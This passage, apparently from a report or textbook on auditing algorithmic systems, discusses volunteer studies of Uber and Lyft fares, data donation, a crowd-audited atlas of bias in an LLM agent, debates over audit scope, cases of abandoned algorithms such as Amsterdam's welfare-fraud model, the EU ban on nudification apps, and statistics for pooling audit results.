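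The companies reply that the volunteers weren't pricing the same ride. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that fares can change within seconds as drivers, riders and traffic move. A screenshot records the minute in which the volunteer saved it, but the app may have requested the fare earlier, because Uber holds each quoted fare for a while. Two screenshots from 8:26 could therefore show fares from different moments. Uber adds that a burst of requests for one route might look like a rise in demand, so the test could have changed the prices. Lyft made the same objection. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, its head of ride-hailing, Patil (2026), wrote that two minutes can make a meaningful difference to a fare.

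These are real weaknesses. Consumer Reports couldn't control for driver supply, traffic changes or phone location errors, most of which outsiders can't see. But constant change doesn't fit all the evidence, because on many routes large numbers of people saw almost the same fare. On one Florida route, 40 riders saw prices between $65.93 and $65.99. Christo Wilson, who co-led the pymetrics audit and has also audited Uber and Lyft for the city of San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have caused such large effects.

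Uber has a better argument about the size of the differences, which is that more than 80% of the original fares in the data it received were, by its account, within 5% of the median. A few outliers and generous discounts can still create a large gap between the highest and lowest fares. CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* describes a smaller test in which eight people in one room in Los Angeles looked up five rides, and their fares often differed by only a few cents.

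### When is a discount fake?

Nearly half of the fares came with an apparent discount, and Consumer Reports concluded that 12.4% of these discounts were fake. In these cases, the discounted fare was still higher than the median fare without a discount, according to its letter asking the FTC to investigate (Consumer Reports, 2026).

Uber objects that this test would also flag genuine discounts. Suppose the median fare on a route is $10, but one rider's trip costs $12 because fewer drivers are nearby. A $1 promotion reduces that rider's fare to $11. The rider has saved a dollar, yet Consumer Reports would count the discount as fake. The objection is sound, so the accuracy of the 12.4% figure depends on how much of the variation in base fares has a legitimate cause.

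Individual cases can be more convincing than the percentage. One volunteer on the Florida route saw a crossed-out fare of $82.08 beside a new fare of $65.95, the same fare the 40 other riders saw. The app displayed the label "Fares lower than usual". Uber says this label compares the fare with past prices and doesn't advertise a promotion. Uber and Consumer Reports therefore agree that the label didn't mean a special price, but they disagree about whether a rider would think it did. A survey of riders could settle that disagreement, which fare data can't do.

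The share of fares with discounts that Consumer Reports found may not hold for ordinary riders either. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analysed records of completed rides and found advertised discounts on about 12% of Uber rides and 21% of Lyft rides in 2025. Consumer Reports found a much higher share, possibly because it counted every crossed-out price, looked at quotes instead of completed rides, or had volunteers who received unusually many offers.

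### One wrong setting

Consumer Reports (2026) originally announced a median gap of about 50%. On 25 June 2026 Uber wrote to point out three mistakes in the data. Two volunteers had entered the wrong address, and a third had set the app to Uber Reserve, which is for rides booked in advance and usually costs more. Removing the third volunteer's five fares reduced the median gap from 49.8% to 42.4%. The corrections also raised the share of fake discounts from 10.8% to 12.4%.

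One person could have this much effect because the gap on each route depends only on its highest and lowest prices. Suppose 49 people see fares between $20 and $22, and one person with the wrong setting sees $30. That person raises the gap from 10% to 50% but barely changes the average fare. The gap also tends to grow as more people take part, simply because a larger group is more likely to include an unusual fare. One mistake would have much less effect on a measure such as the share of riders whose fare was more than 5% from the median.

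Errors were easier to spot in Instacart's data than in the ride fare data because Instacart's prices fell into groups. A shopper with the wrong item stood out from those groups, but a rider with the wrong setting looked like any other rider with a high fare.

| | Instacart | Uber and Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| What volunteers priced | 18 to 20 identical groceries from one store | A ride between the same two points |
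| Timing | Simultaneous, in a guided session | Generally within six minutes |
| Innocent reasons for prices to differ | Few | Traffic, demand, nearby drivers, location errors |
| Strongest evidence | Groups of people with identical prices for every item | Many people with nearly the same fare, while others saw a different one |
| Main thing left unexplained | Why a person was in a particular group | How much came from the market, from promotions or from the rider's data |

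Consumer Reports could have strengthened the fare study by having each volunteer request the same ride several times in a row. That would have shown how much one person's fare varies between identical requests. Only larger differences between people would have needed another explanation.

### Donated records

The volunteers in both price studies followed a script. In data donation, people instead share records of their ordinary use, which can cover months or years. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a project based at Princeton University since 2022, helps workers pool their data to investigate the systems that manage them, even if the company won't cooperate (Waag's *The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO)*).

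Pooling is useful here because drivers know what they earn but don't always see what the passenger paid. The Observatory analysed trip data from Oregon for Consumer Reports and calculated that Uber kept 44% of the average fare and Lyft 52%. Uber puts its own share at about 20%, mainly because it subtracts the cost of insurance. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School used donated records from three Uber drivers and found that the company's share had passed 50% in many cities. The three had completed more than 50,000 rides between them, but their records can't show whether Uber treats other drivers differently, however many rides they cover.

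Another Princeton study combines donated records with a scripted test. Volunteers install a browser extension that searches for preset Uber rides from their own accounts for up to three weeks, without booking any (Princeton University's *Privacy Policy* (2026)). They then request a copy of the data Uber holds about them and upload it, for which they receive $10 (Princeton University's *Adult Consent Form* (2026)). Because the same accounts search repeatedly, the researchers can look for people whose fares are consistently high and check whether anything in their history predicts the high fares. But volunteers must have taken at least five Uber rides in the past year and use the Chrome browser often, so the study will provide little evidence about new customers or people who only use their phones.

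### What students sent to MonitrLLM

People can also donate conversations with chatbots. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation along with its purpose, how it went, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The researchers tested it for two weeks with 26 students at one US university, who submitted 206 reports. The researchers could analyse 194 of these, because the conversation links in the other 12 had been deactivated.

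The students gave an average rating of 4.19, but 23.1% of the conversations did not meet their goals. Neither the rating nor the transcript alone would have revealed all of these failures. One student asked 16 follow-up questions and gave the conversation a 4, then noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those without. The follow-up questions may not be the cause, since people also ask them when the first answer was poor.

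The 23.1% covers only the conversations these students chose to report, so it isn't ChatGPT's failure rate, even for them. The researchers asked them to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on and to leave out private ones. Students might have skipped quick, successful questions as too dull, which would make the failure rate look too high, or failed conversations about their health as too personal, which would make it look too low. They also couldn't report mistakes they hadn't noticed, so the seven conversations with factual errors are probably an undercount. Ojewale and colleagues rightly present the figures as a demonstration of the tool.

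Auditors can reduce this bias by asking volunteers to donate every conversation from a randomly chosen day. That would stop volunteers from picking the interesting ones, but more people might refuse to take part.

### Removing names is not enough

Donated data can reveal a lot about the donor. An Uber file includes every trip a customer has taken, their food orders, their rating and how they pay. Princeton University deletes names, birthdays and phone numbers and limits who can see the rest. MonitrLLM gives each user a random identifier instead of an account, and lets them view and delete their submissions at any time. But even without a name, a list of trips can point to someone's home and workplace, and a conversation can contain details about other people who never agreed to share them. Facebook raised a similar objection to the Ad Observatory.

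Anonymising data protects volunteers even less from the company that already holds the originals. Consumer Reports removed names, phone numbers and some route information before it gave Uber its data. On 16 June 2026, Uber wrote that it couldn't match the data to its records. Nine days later, it told Consumer Reports that it had identified the volunteers. Derek Kravitz, the lead reporter, said that Uber had identified all 174 (The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026)). He worried most about the drivers who had helped, because Uber could deactivate their accounts. By July, he hadn't heard of any deactivations.

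Organisers should warn volunteers about this before they sign up. They could publish less detail, for example by rounding fares, but that would make the results harder for outsiders to check. In this case, Uber found real mistakes by identifying people. It would be safer for an independent body to compare the volunteers' records with the company's and tell each side only which entries were wrong.

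### A crowd-audited atlas of bias

Volunteers and paid participants can contribute judgements as well as data. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) found examples of bias with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. In August and October 2026, they used a crowd to decide which examples deserved attention.

The researchers paired 268 everyday activities from a US government time-use survey with each of race, gender identity and political ideology, for 804 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then played 20 invented people from each group and made the choice for each of them. The researchers measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing a given action, and found 506 cases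 in which it was statistically significant.

Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, for example, while every character in the other ideological groups did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In nearly half of cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, so the model portrayed a varied group of people as all alike.

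The researchers then showed 306 of the cases, two at a time, to 500 paid adults in the United States and asked which deserved priority for a review of AI bias. The participants made 8,010 choices and favoured cases with high stakes and cases in which a whole group chose the same thing. The size of the difference mattered only for political ideology.

Participants who saw the same pair made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When their choices were combined, 36 cases still stood out as higher priority and 34 as lower. About 17 cases would have stood out if the choices had been random.

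More seriously, the participants' explanations show that they sometimes let a stereotype pass because it seemed plausible. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another wrote that it "definitely fits". Others flagged a result because it contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called their child's carer more often than female ones did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong, since women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

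A crowd that shares a stereotype may give cases that show it a low priority, and adding more people with the same beliefs won't correct this. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, even though some of them were extreme. In one case, which the crowd ranked 276th of 306, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The study doesn't establish why. Alexander and colleagues recommend that auditors deliberately include people from the groups the cases portray, and record disagreements alongside the ranking.

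The explanations come from a small part of the crowd. The researchers asked 199 people for them and, after removing empty, off-task and apparently automated answers, had 451 explanations from 88 people. These are good evidence that some participants accept stereotypes, but they can't reliably show how many do.

### Why the atlas can't show how common bias is

The 63% figure (506 of 804) doesn't estimate how often AI agents are biased in everyday decisions, because the researchers were searching for bias rather than sampling decisions. If a scenario produced no significant difference, the model could write a new one, up to three times, using the size of the previous difference as feedback. The researchers stopped expanding the atlas when it became too expensive, so the number of cases partly reflects their budget.

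Repeated attempts also produce false alarms. A combination in which the groups didn't differ has up to a 19% chance of passing a 5% threshold at least once in four attempts, and the researchers didn't correct for this. But false alarms are probably not the main problem, because when the researchers ran the 306 cases on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time.

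More importantly, nobody knows how often real users put agents in situations like these. The model wrote scenarios that would force a choice between two values, and the researchers told it which group each character belonged to. A real agent might have to guess a user's race or politics, or might never consider them. To estimate how common bias is, an auditor would need to randomly sample the decisions people delegate to agents, test each one without rewriting it, and count how many had results that differed between groups.

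## Can an audit ask whether a product should exist?

An auditor can measure a product's errors precisely without considering whether anybody should use it. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. A statistician can test whether the coin lands heads half the time and whether the person tossing it cheats, but neither test shows whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision.

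### Four questions about a hiring game

Whether a product is acceptable may mean any of four things: whether it meets its specification, whether it works at all, whether its objective is legitimate, or whether anyone should build or use it. Pymetrics, the candidate-screening company that paid for its own audit, shows how different these questions can be. Its applicants play games that supposedly measure qualities such as extroversion and generosity. A client's ideal current employees play the same games, and the software picks the applicants whose play resembles theirs.

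| Question | What it means for pymetrics | What the auditors did |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet its specification? | Does the company screen out models that break the four-fifths rule, as it says? | Checked the code and the tests, and passed them |
| Does it work at all? | Do the games measure generosity, and does the result predict who will do the job well? | Took the games as given |
| Is its objective legitimate? | Should an employer look for people who resemble its current staff? | Made no comment |
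| Should anyone build or use it? | Should a game help decide who gets a job, even if it predicts performance? | Made no comment |

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. A tool that chose applicants by star sign could select men and women at equal rates and still be useless. A tool that accurately predicted which applicants would join a trade union would be effective, but few people would defend its objective. Even an effective tool with a legitimate objective might not be worth using, for example if it had to film applicants in their homes and an ordinary interview did nearly as well. A bad objective isn't always a reason to abandon a product, since changing the objective may largely fix it, as with the health-care algorithm.

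Evidence is enough to determine whether a product meets its specification and whether it works. Deciding whether its objective is legitimate, or whether it should exist, also requires a value judgement.

The company often decides which of these questions an auditor may examine. Geiger and colleagues give the example of HireVue, another candidate-screening company. It hired an independent firm that found no bias, but it didn't let the firm examine its most controversial features, including facial analysis. The pymetrics auditors did not test for bias against combined groups such as Black women, partly because, they said, the relevant US regulators don't recognise that kind of discrimination. Geiger and colleagues reply that New York City, San Francisco and Canada all prohibit it. So even checking a product against a specification can involve a disputed choice about whose rules to apply.

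### The case for a narrow audit

One argument against asking in an audit whether a product should exist is that it could make the auditor less credible. People believe an auditor because the auditor compares a product with a standard, and anyone who accepts that standard can check the result. Gender Shades measured only how accurately three face-analysis products classified faces. None of the companies disputed the figures, and IBM and Microsoft promised to improve. When some of the same researchers tested the products again two years later, they found no significant differences by gender or skin colour.

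The companies used those figures to improve their products, while campaigners used them to argue that the police shouldn't have such products at all. If the auditors had called for a ban in their findings, the companies could more easily have dismissed the whole study as campaigning.

Auditors often have no agreed standard for judging whether a product should exist, and they can't settle that disagreement by measurement. For example, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 60% of Indian citizens supported using face recognition to identify protesters. It also describes an international campaign to stop governments using the technology in Hyderabad, New York and Jerusalem.

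Auditors also have no mandate to settle such disputes. Voters can remove legislators, and people can appeal a court's ruling, but nobody elects an auditor. An auditor with the authority to condemn a product's purpose could also approve it. Companies could then shop around for an auditor who approved, and cite that approval when the public objected. The people who most distrust these products therefore have good reason to deny auditors this power, especially auditors whom companies pay.

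### The case for a broad audit

Those who want broader audits reply that somebody has already made a policy choice by the time the auditor arrives. An institution decides what to predict and turns that decision into a technical target. The auditor checks the system against the target, and the institution presents the result to the public with the authority of an audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this process "bias laundering", and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

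The danger is greatest when a product rests on bad science. Sloane warns in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that audits can "legitimize technologies that shouldn't even exist". An auditor could truthfully certify that the star-sign tool treated men and women equally, but the certification would make it look like a serious product. ICLR Blogposts adds that regulators who see a favourable report may decide they don't need to investigate further.

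A company can try to decide what an audit examines. The company behind ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts the police to sounds like gunshots, offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential review of its source code, without any data. It hoped to reassure people about the microphones' "narrow focus", including its claim that it doesn't store conversations. The ACLU declined because it lacked the resources and because the code alone wouldn't settle the matter. Many critics worried that ShotSpotter mostly monitored poor and minority neighbourhoods and sent more police there, which even a flawless code review would not have addressed.

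In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, examined 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to ShotSpotter alerts ended with no report of a crime. The company commissioned a study that criticized this finding on the grounds that a gun crime can happen without anyone filing a report. The 86% is therefore not a measured rate of false alarms, but it still matters to a city deciding whether to keep the system, because it shows how often officers went to a neighbourhood and recorded no crime.

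A more accurate product can do more harm. Critics of police face recognition argued that fixing the errors that Gender Shades found would make surveillance of minority neighbourhoods more effective. A defender of narrow audits can answer that this is an objection to surveillance, which citizens can raise without an auditor's help. That answer works well when an audit reports failures, which a company can't easily use as an endorsement, but less well when the product passes.

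The auditors who retested the face-analysis products described passing a statistical test as a low bar and recommended that auditors publish the limits of their scope. Auditors could write on the first page of a pymetrics report, for example, that nobody had checked whether the games predict performance. This would take almost no effort and wouldn't require auditors to take a position on whether the product should exist.

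### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu go further and propose that auditors add a four-part "power test" to their checks of accuracy and fairness. But they agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities.

| Question | What an auditor would document |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, which proxies they used, and what would happen without automation |
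| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and computers, and whether an institution could change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data |
| Who receives the benefits and bears the errors? | Who saves money, and whether the savings come from giving applicants, patients or workers more to do |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a remedy in time |

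They would reserve the test for systems that materially affect things such as jobs, health care, welfare, credit and policing. They would also build it into existing assessments and purchasing rules instead of creating a new regulator.

Most of these questions, such as whether a hospital considered predicting illness instead of cost, have factual answers, so an auditor can investigate them without claiming a right to make policy. The answers are hard to get because they are in contracts, minutes and people's memories, which black-box queries can't reach. Public bodies sometimes have to disclose such records. Johnson and colleagues describe how students at Carnegie Mellon University used a public-records request to learn that Pittsburgh had introduced a predictive policing model without meaningfully consulting the communities it covered. Private companies rarely have to answer such requests.

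The power test has no pass mark. A company could truthfully report that it alone defined the problem and that applicants have no way to appeal, and then keep selling the product. Other people still have to decide whether the product should exist, though the test gives them better evidence.

Some existing procedures include a decision about whether a product should exist. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organisations document a system's purpose, consult outsiders, and decide whether the system is appropriate and should go ahead. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified, who has a stake in it, and what good and bad consequences it could have. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but it only encourages them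 to involve affected groups "where appropriate". The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

These procedures avoid giving auditors too much power, but the organisation that wants the system still makes NIST's go-or-no-go decision. An independent auditor could make it harder to approve a project without scrutiny by publishing evidence, before the decision, about the system's purpose and the option of using no AI. For pymetrics, the auditor would compare how well the games and an ordinary interview predict performance. The employer would then have to explain in public why it chose the games. This seems the best division of labour where no law settles the matter, though it will achieve little unless someone has both the power to cancel the project and a reason to do so.

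### Refusing to take part

Some critics object even to broad audits because they think people who help improve a harmful system also help keep it going. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) compares such people with architects. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement. The campaigners argued that good design hardly matters if the people inside shouldn't be there.

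The article also describes a case from AI. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was on a team that wanted to improve algorithms for deciding which defendants to release before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that this would reinforce an unjust system. The team instead built a model that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of their liberty.

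The main argument against refusal is harm reduction. If careful architects won't design a prison, less careful ones will, and the prisoners may be worse off. Similarly, if an auditor turns a company down, the company can hire a less demanding one, and people the product harms may lose their best chance of proving the harm.

Auditors can refuse a contract and still investigate. The ACLU declined ShotSpotter's offer, and the MacArthur Justice Center later got useful evidence independently from police records. Refusal makes most sense when the company controls the scope and mainly wants a certificate, and less sense when an auditor can publish freely and the people affected want the evidence.

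### How organisations came to abandon algorithms

Organisations sometimes decide that a system shouldn't exist. Johnson and colleagues studied what they call algorithm abandonment, in which whoever controls a system stops designing, developing or using it because of actual or potential harm. They collected cases from research papers, web searches, conversations with experts and three databases of AI incidents, and ran extra searches for cases outside Western countries. They chose 40 cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding more when new cases revealed no new themes.

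By the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. This 60% is not a success rate for campaigns in general, because the researchers looked for well-documented cases, and campaigns that nobody noticed would have left little to find. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one of its users had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts because some police departments stopped using it, although others did not.

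Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organisation chose to stop. Few organisations explained why, and those that did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part. The decision often followed publicity. Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped an algorithm for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. When a user posted harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying. The vice-president later withdrew the accusation, and the association abandoned the chatbot.

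Going to court to stop an unwilling organisation took much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and one of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessors. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. Consumer products were generally withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms that a whole benefits office depended on.

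Johnson and colleagues call large audits "highly effective" in getting systems abandoned. Their main example is Gender Shades, which many organisations cited when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. This supports part of the narrow view, since an audit that measured only accuracy helped stop people using the products. But Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of similar systems without audits, and they relied on public sources, so their study can't show how much difference the audits made.

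Auditors can also contribute before a system is in use. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. This gave the public evidence about the algorithm while the state could still easily change its plans.

Abandoning an algorithm doesn't always end the product or repair the harm. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and it still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. Most organisations that stopped using an algorithm did not reconsider the decisions they had already made with it.

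### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that caseworkers review every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people, be right more often, and save €2.4 million a year.

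The engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score using 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had applied before. The city consulted the firm Deloitte and several public bodies, all of which approved. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the official Algorithm Register, lists three impact assessments.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's own account, the council thought that using variables such as year of birth was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. By the council's figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected that the city used algorithms on citizens without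 transparency or democratic control.

The engineers removed age and other variables that could cause bias, then continued the project. This dealt with one objection, but the others were about the project itself. The city could answer the charge that Smart Check was disproportionate, because caseworkers already scrutinised every application and the model would have replaced that first review. But this defends the model only by comparison with the existing system, which the council also disliked.

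Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the bias tests on the first version of the model. An applicant was wrongly flagged if their application didn't need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
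| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and better on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The engineers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

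In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations. Lighthouse Reports suggests the flagging threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

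Accounts of the pilot conflict, and it is unclear whether Smart Check was more accurate than the people it was meant to replace. The city reported that the model seemed to do better than the old method and to wrongly flag fewer people, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. But they relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. The journalists' two reports also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot.

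In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination. If the model had passed its bias tests, he would no longer have had this reason to stop it, but the council's objections about personal data and democratic control would have remained. Another city with a better model could accept his reasoning and still start a similar project.

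Stopping the model also had a drawback, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers without correcting their biases. The engineers had tested the caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the return to the old process hard to accept because it had biases too. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the old system discriminated but said the council had always complained about it.

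Auditors who compared Smart Check only with caseworkers would have missed that benefit recipients were more concerned about low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. An auditor using the power test would have had to record which alternatives the city considered, and might have raised these concerns and de Zwart's idea before the city spent an estimated €500,000 on the model.

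The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study in which benefit recipients opposed the use of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic opposition. A government may still overrule that opposition, but it shouldn't treat the right to contest individual decisions as a substitute for consent to the system.

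### Products that EU law forbids

A legislature can decide for everyone whether a product should exist. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act's first bans on unacceptable uses began to apply in February 2025. One prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a system would still be illegal even if an auditor found that it was accurate and treated every group equally.

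In 2026 the EU banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A nudification app causes harm when it works as its developers intended, so tests of accuracy or fairness would not address that harm. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps' purpose was to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women.

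The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines the ban's exact scope. For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. Companies may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make the banned material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to do so and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban doesn't stop companies from developing the technical ability to make such images. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a large company as €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

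An app that advertises nudification can be judged by its purpose alone. A general image generator has to be tested, and an auditor can check whether ordinary users can repeatedly get banned images, whether the safeguards stop obvious workarounds, and whether the company fixes reported problems. The legislature made the value judgement and left a factual standard to test against, which is what supporters of narrow audits ask for. The tests also need repeating because products change. JURIST reports that updates to the image-editing tools of Grok, a chatbot, let users make obscene pictures of real people.

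Auditors must avoid breaking the law themselves when they test for violations. To test for intimate images of adults, they could use photographs of volunteers who have explicitly agreed to this use. Consent can't make child sexual abuse material lawful, and the regulation allows testing for compliance with that part of the ban only where national law provides a defence. An outside auditor would therefore need legal advice in each country before starting.

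A banned product can also remain available. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the European Commission had by then asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Outside auditors can check the companies' answers by searching the app stores and advertisements themselves, which requires only the access any user has.

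## Should auditors share findings with one another?

Outside auditors often don't know what others are testing, so two groups that check app stores for banned nudification apps could easily run the same searches. Sharing findings would save them work and give them stronger evidence, but it could also expose private data, warn the company being audited about a test, or spread one auditor's mistake to the others.

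### What to share, and when

| What auditors share | What other auditors can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw queries and answers | Check for mistakes, repeat the test, reuse the answers for other questions | Exposing personal data, or letting the company prepare for the test |
| Totals, such as "90 of 100 accepted" | Add them to their own totals | Nobody can tell whether they are true |
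| Methods | Run the same test on another product | Copying a flaw in the design |
| Conclusions | Decide what to test next | Repeating a claim they can't check |

Auditors who share before testing can divide up the work. If they share after testing but before publication, they can combine their results. After publication, others can check and repeat the study. Sharing early saves the most work but also makes auditors more likely to influence one another. An auditor who hears that a colleague has found bias against older applicants may look harder for it, or stop looking for other problems.

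### What auditors gain by sharing

Duplicated work is a burden for people who report flaws in AI systems. An attack that works on one language model will often work on others, so a researcher may want to warn a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in all the forms could take a day or more.

Auditors can also cover more people by working together. Realistic test cases, such as patient records and job applications, are scattered among hospitals, employers and civil-society organizations. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that each organization may have only a small, unrepresentative set, but that together these sets could cover the groups of people an audit needs.

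Sharing findings also helps auditors replicate one another's work. For example, when Vohra and Ravikiran failed to replicate earlier findings of bias in language models, other auditors could learn from the result only if they knew which prompts had produced both sets of findings.

Auditors who compare results can find faults that several products share. In the crowd-audited atlas of bias, models from three companies usually ranked the groups in the same order, so a finding about one model is a good reason to test the others. Auditors can't rely on companies to warn each other. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

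### Reusing another auditor's answers

Suppose two auditors each send 400 applications to a hiring tool that accepts 50% of men and 40% of women. One studies sex and tests 200 men and 200 women, which gives the gap a standard error of 5 percentage points. The other studies age, but those 400 applications also specify each applicant's sex. If half of those applicants are women, pooling the results doubles the number of men and women and reduces the standard error by 29%, to 3.5 points, without either auditor sending another query.

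Pooling helps less when one group is rare. If only 10% of applicants are women, the age auditor's sample will include about 40 of them, and pooling reduces the standard error by 23%, to 3.8 points.

De Vos and colleagues studied this kind of sharing with a model in which several "agents" test the same system, each for a different protected attribute. Every agent sends R queries, half to each of the two groups it is comparing. If a group makes up a share p of the population, and m agents share their answers afterwards, the number of answers about that group rises from

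R ÷ 2 to R ÷ 2 + (m − 1) × p × R

The variance of a group's estimated acceptance rate is the variance of a single answer divided by the number of answers. More answers make the estimate more precise, so sharing after testing always helped in this model. An agent's own sampling plan also mattered less as more agents joined, because most of its answers came from the others. In simulations with five agents, drawing people at random worked nearly as well as testing the groups equally.

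In simulations with two agents, sharing reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. The simulations used records about public health insurance, credit and reoffending, and treated each record's outcome as if it were a model's answer.

One auditor controls all the agents in the study, so its results support reusing answers within an organisation but don't show whether separate organisations would trust one another. The formula also covers only random error. In the example with few women, the age auditor would supply 64% of the pooled men but only 17% of the pooled women. If that auditor had deliberately tested many older people, the pooled men would be older than the pooled women, and part of the gap between the sexes could be due to age. Auditors who pool answers need to know how everyone chose their sample to correct for this.

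### When planning together makes the audit worse

De Vos and colleagues found that agreeing in advance to sample every combination of the attributes being studied equally can make the estimates less precise as more auditors join. For example, auditors who study sex, age and disability could divide people into all eight combinations and test each one equally, so that nobody gets overlooked.

With m attributes that each have two values, there are 2^m combinations. The auditors have m × R queries between them, so each combination gets m × R ÷ 2^m. To estimate the acceptance rate for women, they weight each combination that includes women by its share s of all women. The variance of the result is

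variance = σ² × 2^m ÷ (m × R) × (sum of s²)

where σ² is the variance of a single answer, assumed here to be the same in every combination.

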